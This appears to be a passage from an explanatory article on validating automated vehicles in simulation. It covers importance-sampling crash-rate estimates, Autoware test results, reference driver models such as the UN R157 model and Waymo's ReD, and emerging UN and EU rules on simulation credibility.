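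It also leaves out some of Autoware's failures. According to the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the simulation or Autoware behaved abnormally, for instance if Autoware got stuck. So the freeze in the roundabout probably did not affect the crash rate, even though a car stopped in a roundabout is a hazard.

Besides that freeze and the failure to slow down for aggressive drivers, the laps revealed a third fault. Autoware had a green light to turn left at a junction, but it slowed down and stopped in the middle, blocking traffic, because it predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through. That car had a red light, but Autoware's prediction software doesn't take traffic lights into account. The Autoware manual lists this as a known limitation.

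A difference of 1,000 times is too large for sampling error to explain. But it also means this test was not demanding for the method. At Autoware's crash rate, 100 crashes take only about 33,000 miles of plain sampling, which would be expensive but possible. Liu and colleagues could therefore check their estimate by running Autoware in the unaltered traffic and comparing the crash rate with the weighted one. An outside assessor with a similar budget could not run this check on a vehicle as safe as a person, and would have to trust the weights.

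### Demonstrations on the test track

Liu and colleagues then took two real cars to the Mcity track to show that their tests can be run there. The first was a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. In one situation, a dummy car turned left in front of the Tesla, and in the other, a dummy child stepped into the road away from a crosswalk. Both dummies were on motorised platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla used its own sensors and passed all ten cases, five in each situation. These results are encouraging, but five passes out of five are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% in each situation.

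The other car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, drove several laps of the track with no other real vehicles on it. The background vehicles existed only in the simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln and received the Lincoln's position in return, so this test also bypassed perception. In one lap, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. Liu and colleagues say the Lincoln had right of way but could have avoided the collision by driving more carefully.

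The Lincoln's crashes were similar to those in the simulation, which suggests that unrealistic brakes or steering did not cause the simulated crashes. The similarity is not evidence that the traffic is realistic, because the same simulator generated the traffic in both tests.

### What does "unbiased" mean?

The Michigan papers describe their crash rates as unbiased. In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues define this as having "the same mathematical expectations" as estimates from the base traffic. If they repeated the whole test many times, their results would average to the crash rate that plain sampling in that traffic would eventually give. The definition does not mention real roads, so an unbiased estimate can still be wrong if the base traffic doesn't match them.

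A realistic overall crash rate in the base traffic doesn't rule out such errors. For example, if drivers in one simulator make 30 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and other drivers fail to avoid a crash in 10% of cases, there are three crashes per million miles, the Michigan rate. A second simulator with 300 mistakes per million miles, of which 1% lead to a crash, has the same rate. If a vehicle under test encounters other drivers' mistakes at these rates and fails to avoid a crash in half of cases, it will have 15 crashes per million miles in the first simulator and 150 in the second. Importance sampling would measure either figure precisely.

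To find out which simulator is right, a tester would need to know how often people make mistakes that others correct. Near misses are the best available evidence, and they are much more common than crashes.

### Crashes that the method doesn't foresee

Even if the base traffic is perfect, an unbiased method can give a misleading answer in almost every test. In the earlier example, dangerous cut-ins cause one crash per million encounters, and the test makes them 3,000 times as frequent. Suppose the vehicle under test also has a fault that makes it crash once per million encounters with drivers who do nothing unusual. The stand-in model doesn't have this fault, so the method treats these encounters as safe and leaves them as they are. The true crash rate is now 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

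In a test of 10,000 encounters, there is a 99% chance that the fault never causes a crash, and the estimate will then be about 10⁻⁶, half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, the fault causes a crash with a weight of about 1, which counts as much as 3,000 of the cut-in crashes. The estimate then jumps to about 10⁻⁴, 50 times the true rate. The method is unbiased because the average over many tests is correct, but a single test will almost certainly give a figure that is much too low. The margin of error won't reveal the problem, because it is based only on the crashes that occurred.

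A tester can at least check whether one or two crashes account for most of the estimate. If they do, the method has missed something, and the estimated crash rate is unreliable. But the check works only if the unforeseen crash happens to occur during the test.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, produced this kind of failure in an experiment. An automated vehicle was overtaking a slower car that could also pull out to overtake, and it risked hitting that car from behind. When they used a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the vehicle under test, the estimate did not settle at the true crash rate. They explain that a cautious stand-in avoids some crashes that the vehicle under test would not avoid, so the method misses the situations that lead to them.

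To fix this, they combined three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious styles, so that a situation counts as critical if any of them might crash. This gave the correct crash rate for all three vehicles they tested. They then used extra tests to find which stand-ins most resembled each vehicle, and gave those more influence. The table shows the average number of runs needed and, in brackets, the reduction compared with plain sampling.

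| Vehicle under test | Plain sampling | Three stand-ins, equal influence | Three stand-ins, adjusted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 million | 4.46 million (28 times) | 2.78 million (44 times) |
| The same model with other parameters | 70.1 million | 1.94 million (36 times) | 1.52 million (46 times) |
| Driver trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million (27 times) | 3.67 million (43 times) |

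Finding the right adjustment took fewer than 50,000 extra tests per vehicle, far fewer than the adjustment saved. The reduction in testing was still much smaller than the 2,100-fold reduction Feng and colleagues achieved on their highway, although the two experiments used different roads and vehicles.

One of the three stand-ins, the Intelligent Driver Model, was also one of the vehicles under test, an advantage that assessors of commercial software would not have. Yang and colleagues say that the stand-ins must be varied enough to cover every situation that is critical for the vehicle under test, but nobody can be sure that they are when the vehicle's software is a black box. A model of human driving would not predict a fault like Autoware's freeze in the roundabout, which depended on the exact position of one other car.

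Their 2022 method deals with unstable weights after the test is over. It uses the stand-ins to calculate a second quantity, h(x), for each run, whose average θ is known in advance. The adjusted result for a run is

W(x) × I(x) − h(x) + θ

Subtracting h(x) and adding θ cancel out on average, so the estimate stays the same. But if h(x) tends to be high when the weighted result is high, the adjusted results vary less, and the tester needs fewer runs. In a similar overtaking test, this reduced the number of runs by about another factor of ten. Yang and colleagues apply the correction only at critical moments, because with ten stand-ins and ten seconds of driving, a full version would need 10¹⁰² terms. The correction makes better use of the crashes in a test, but it can't account for a kind of crash that never occurred in it.

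## Does a simulated crash say anything about the road?

Importance sampling can measure precisely how often a vehicle crashes in simulated traffic, but that rate includes some crashes that could never happen on a road and others that have little to do with how well the vehicle drives. Testers need to sort the crashes before they can interpret the rate.

### Four kinds of crash

Suppose the vehicle under test is driving at 30 m/s (67 mph) on a motorway, with cars on both sides, and takes half a second to start braking.

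| Kind of crash | Example |
|---|---|
| Caused by the vehicle under test | It changes lanes into a space that another car already occupies. |
| Caused by a background driver, but avoidable | A car doing 20 m/s cuts in 20 m ahead. Braking at 3.3 m/s² would prevent a collision, but the vehicle brakes too gently. |
| Unavoidable | The same car cuts in 8 m ahead. Only 3 m remain when braking starts, so the vehicle would need 17 m/s², about twice what a car can manage on a dry road. |
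| Artefact of the model | The car in front stops dead on an empty road, because its driver model learned from people who braked for things the recording car couldn't see. |

Some artefacts are easy to recognise, such as cars leaving the road before the collision, which Peng and colleagues found was much more common in crashes from two earlier generators than in crashes from CrashSim. But real drivers also sometimes brake for no visible reason, so a tester can't always tell whether a single crash like the one in the table is an artefact. The fault may only be detectable from how often simulated drivers brake this way. A crash caused by an artefact can also be avoidable, since a vehicle that kept a longer gap might have stopped in time. It therefore makes sense to check whether the background driver behaved realistically before assigning blame.

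The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes also needs a definition. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues defined it using recordings of human drivers. They rated a case high-risk if it required harder braking than 99% of the recorded drivers had used, and infeasible if it required harder braking than any of them had used. People rarely need to brake as hard as they can in everyday traffic, so a car could avoid a crash in some of the cases rated infeasible.

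The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes also depends on how far back the analysis starts. Once the cut-in at 8 m has begun, the software can't avoid a crash, but it might have avoided one by dropping back when the other car started to drift. Autoware could likewise have avoided its right-of-way crashes at the roundabout by acting earlier.

### Adding the four kinds together

Suppose human drivers have 30 crashes per 10 million miles and the vehicle under test has 60, so it is twice as dangerous. The simulator reproduces both figures, but it also adds 300 crashes per 10 million miles that are artefacts of the simulation, whoever is driving. The simulated totals are then 330 for human drivers and 360 for the vehicle.

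If a tester compares this with the real human rate, the vehicle will seem 12 times as dangerous as a person. If the tester instead compares it with a simulated human driver in the same traffic, who crashes 330 times, the vehicle will seem only 9% worse. The same test can therefore make the vehicle look far too dangerous or far too safe, depending on the comparison.

Artefacts also make improvements harder to detect. If the developers cut the vehicle's genuine crashes from 60 to 30, its total falls only from 360 to 330. The random error in the difference between two such counts is about 26, so the improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

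Removing the artefacts solves this only if the sorting is accurate. A developer who dismisses 20 of the 60 genuine crashes as artefacts understates the vehicle's crash rate by a third. Setting the criteria before the test reduces that risk. Testers who compare the crash rate with police statistics should count unavoidable crashes, because police statistics include them too.

### Would a competent driver have crashed?

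A *reference driver model* is a simulated human driver who takes the place of the vehicle under test in the same situation. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the vehicle should have avoided it too. If the reference driver also crashes, the tester has grounds to call the crash unavoidable.

UN Regulation 157 uses this idea for automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway lane. Under the regulation, the system should do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation includes two models as guidance on which crashes such a driver could prevent when another car cuts in, when the car ahead brakes, or when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower car.

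The "competent and careful" model handles a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its own lane.
2. When the car leaves this zone, the model waits 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to react.
3. It then brakes, but only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

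The delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. If a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane drifts across at 0.5 m/s, the model can start braking when the car is 10 cm over the line. If the car swerves at 1.5 m/s, it will be 1.25 m over the line before the model can start braking.

The alternative, the fuzzy safety model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

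*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. In each one, a car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video, removed the driver's braking, and used each model to determine when to brake instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

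| Compared with the person | "Competent and careful" model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without crashing | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The three crashes happened when the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, as expected from the fixed delay. In five events, the fuzzy model braked more than two seconds before the person did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

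Both errors matter for an approval test. If the reference driver reacts too late, the vehicle can pass despite crashes that real people avoided. If the reference driver brakes at every small drift, it may avoid a crash during a sudden cut-in that no ordinary driver could have seen coming, so the test would count an unavoidable crash against the vehicle.

The sample somewhat favours the human drivers because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. This bias is probably small, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The sample also excludes distracted drivers, which suits a standard of careful driving, and drivers who swerved, which neither model can do. Three simulated crashes in 38 events are good evidence of a fault but only a rough measure of how often it matters.

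### A reference driver that responds to surprise

NIEON, Waymo's reference model from 2022, represents a "non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict" and mainly predicts when a person would respond. The reaction starts when events differ from what the driver expected, rather than at a fixed distance from the centre of the lane, so it can come sooner when a situation gets worse quickly.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which also chooses between braking, swerving and doing both. The research behind it is a joint project with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and compares it with people in three situations.

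*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver prefers to hold its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance, and not crash. At each step, it does the following:

1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how fast its image is growing. It can't detect growth below a certain rate, so it notices a distant car's braking late.
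2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. If the car has already broken a rule, the model gives more weight to further violations.
3. It works out how badly its current plan fits its preferences, given those paths. This measure of surprise builds up from step to step.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan. Until then, it carries on with the old one.
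5. It compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best it has found. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

If the threshold is 1 and the danger adds 0.2 at each step, the driver responds after five steps, or after two if the danger adds 0.5. The driver therefore reacts sooner when the danger is more urgent, whereas the delay in the UN model is fixed. In one simulation, the driver was following 1.5 seconds behind a car that braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise and 0.2 to reach the brake.

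Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit two situations, one in which a car ahead brakes and one in which an oncoming car strays into the driver's lane. The oncoming car followed one of three paths, copied from a University of Leeds experiment in which 21 or 22 people faced each path. Most people got past the car when it cut across steeply or came over only slightly, but most crashed when it headed straight for them at a medium angle. The model reproduced this pattern and crashed in about 82% of its runs at the medium angle.

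The third situation is better evidence because the researchers left the model's settings unchanged. In a Canadian experiment with 26 people in each of two versions, people approached a green light as another car turned right on red into their lane. In the first version, the other car had been waiting at the line, and both the people and the model usually avoided it. In the second, it came through without stopping, and both often crashed. Typical reaction times for the people and the model differed by no more than about 0.2 seconds. The model crashed slightly less often than people in the second version, perhaps because it has no lapses of attention, while about a tenth of the participants never visibly reacted.

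The researchers also removed parts of the model to find out why it crashed. Without the assumption that other drivers follow the rules, it avoided nearly every crash at the Canadian junction. When it predicted a single path for the other car instead of several possible ones, it avoided all of them. The crashes therefore came from assuming the other driver would follow the rules and from uncertainty about what that driver would do, which are plausible reasons for a human to crash.

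The model's crash rate also depends on how many plans it can compare. When it could compare ten times as many, the rate at the medium angle fell from about 82% to 52%. Using a reference driver that compares more plans would therefore reclassify some unavoidable crashes as avoidable. Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a careful, competent driver, but in the paper the model is fitted to what people did, including their crashes. Regulators should decide whether a robotaxi has to do better than those people did.

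The model's results are probabilities, so a single run can't show whether a crash was avoidable. If the reference driver crashes in 82% of runs and the vehicle under test crashes in 40%, the vehicle has done well despite its crashes.

ReD is a clear advance on the UN models for the conflicts in the paper, but those conflicts are simple. Each involves one other car, which never reacts to the driver, and ReD does not account for fog, rain or glare. Waymo says ReD can also show how a driver avoids getting into a conflict, but the three comparisons with people tested only conflicts that the experiment forced on them. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, which uses ReD to assess its own vehicles. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check it.

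Comparison with a reference driver cannot show on its own whether a crash is an artefact of the simulation. If a faulty background driver model makes a car jump two metres sideways, the reference driver will crash too, and the tester may record the crash as unavoidable even though it could never happen on a real road. The background driver model therefore needs a separate check. Schumann and colleagues made such a check by testing ADAPT, a leading learned model for predicting traffic, on the oncoming-car experiment, and found that it did not match what people did. They suggest that its training data contained too few emergencies and that its training goal was too simple. Their result concerns one model in one situation, but it supports the suspicion that learned drivers are least realistic just before a crash.

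### From simulated crashes to a road record

The most direct test of a simulator would be to use it to predict a particular vehicle's crash rate, then compare the prediction with that vehicle's record on the road. The testers would simulate the same software on the roads where the vehicle drove, define a crash the same way for both figures, and finalize their prediction before looking at the record.

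The experiments with NeuralNDE and TeraSim don't include this comparison. NeuralNDE's crash results are about human traffic, and Liu and colleagues used TeraSim to estimate Autoware's crash rate on a closed track, not on public roads.

A direct test would need a large fleet. A vehicle that crashes at the Michigan rate would have about 30 crashes in 10 million miles, which gives a margin of error of about 36%. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles. If its cars crashed at a fifth of the Michigan rate, that distance would produce about 120 crashes and a margin of 18%, although the software has changed during that time. Testers would also have to compare crash types, because a simulator could produce too many artefacts and too few rear-end collisions and still get the total right.

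Near-crashes would provide more data, but how often they become crashes depends on the kind of encounter. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) counted how often events of different severity involved a turn at a junction.

| Type of event | Share involving a turn at a junction |
|---|---|
| Near-crashes in SHRP2 | 12.7% |
| Crashes in SHRP2 | 19.4% |
| Vehicles in non-fatal crashes reported to US police | 27.3% |
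| Vehicles in fatal US crashes | 13.3% |

SHRP2 contains roughly 7,000 near-crashes and 2,000 crashes. Given these shares, there are about 2.3 near-crashes per crash at turns and 3.8 elsewhere. A simulator that turned near-crashes into crashes at one fixed rate would therefore produce too few crashes at turns, even if all its near-crashes were realistic. The police figures are less comparable with those from SHRP2 because the two sources define junctions and turns differently.

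### Will people drive the same way around an autonomous vehicle?

Even a perfect simulation of today's traffic could give the wrong crash rate if people treat an autonomous vehicle differently from a car with a driver. They might pull out in front of it more readily if they expect it always to yield, or leave it more room if they distrust it. If people cut in front of it twice as often because they recognise it as autonomous, it will have about twice as many cut-in crashes as the simulator predicts.

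The vehicle's own driving style could have a similar effect. If it brakes where people normally wouldn't, the drivers behind it will face situations that are rare in recordings of human traffic, so a learned driver model will have few examples of how people respond.

Some recordings may already include part of this effect. Waymo's recordings come from its own cars, whose roof sensors are easy to recognise, so a model trained on them may have learned how people behave near such a car. NeuralNDE, by contrast, learned from roadside recordings of ordinary traffic. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the gaps people accept in front of autonomous and ordinary cars on the same streets at the same times of day. They would have to repeat the comparison as people became used to autonomous cars.

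### A driver model in another country

A driver model can also fail in places with different rules or habits. In the Canadian experiment, a driver could legally turn right on red after giving way. In most of Europe, drivers do not expect anyone to turn on an ordinary red light, so a European might be slower to notice the danger. Schumann and colleagues have not tested their model outside Britain and North America. They warn that its assumptions about traffic rules, acceptable manoeuvres and the use of one foot for both pedals may not hold elsewhere.

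The background to the UN lane-keeping regulation's "competent and careful" model comes from Japan's car manufacturers' association, the regulation applies in Europe, and Olleja and colleagues tested the model on American drivers. National driving habits could therefore explain some of the half-second delay, though they are unlikely to explain why the model ignores sideways speed. There is more evidence that the fuzzy model is oversensitive, because an earlier test on German motorway recordings also found that it braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

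A European project called BERTHA is trying to represent more of this variety. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) lists culture among the influences on how people drive, and says the project will share its driver models through an open-source repository. More models would help, but a tester would still need local recordings to know which one fits.

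### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions: UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

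GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a regulation-tracking website, says the global version requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The manufacturer presents its evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft did not set a single performance figure for vehicles to meet. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

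The European Union also has rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, its legal database. They include criteria for assessing results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that run a simulated test. Technical guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on the credibility of these toolchains. The UN rules for driver assistance, under which a person remains responsible for the car, have a similar annex and are also on EUR-Lex.

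The global regulation does not take effect automatically in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must run its own process and can decline to adopt the rules if it gives a reason. In October, the agency submitted a paper to the UN group listing possible further topics, including "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies" (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

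Britain is working with the European Commission on a proposal to let manufacturers replace some physical tests with virtual ones. The proposal builds on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among its unresolved issues.

NHTSA's outline of the draft global regulation covers the testing environment, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. Neither the outline nor the GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions a realistic crash rate for the simulated traffic. Assessors could still ask for one as part of a credibility assessment, but only if they examined the driver models as well as the vehicle. A simulator might reproduce a car's stopping distance on a test track to within a few centimetres and still surround the car with drivers who never make a mistake. Draft guidance on the new UN rules includes a framework for simulation credibility, according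 to GlobalAutoRegs, so it would be a sensible place to address the behaviour of background drivers.

The requirement to monitor vehicles after deployment could be just as useful. If manufacturers also had to file the crash rates they predicted in simulation, regulators could compare those predictions with what happened on the road.
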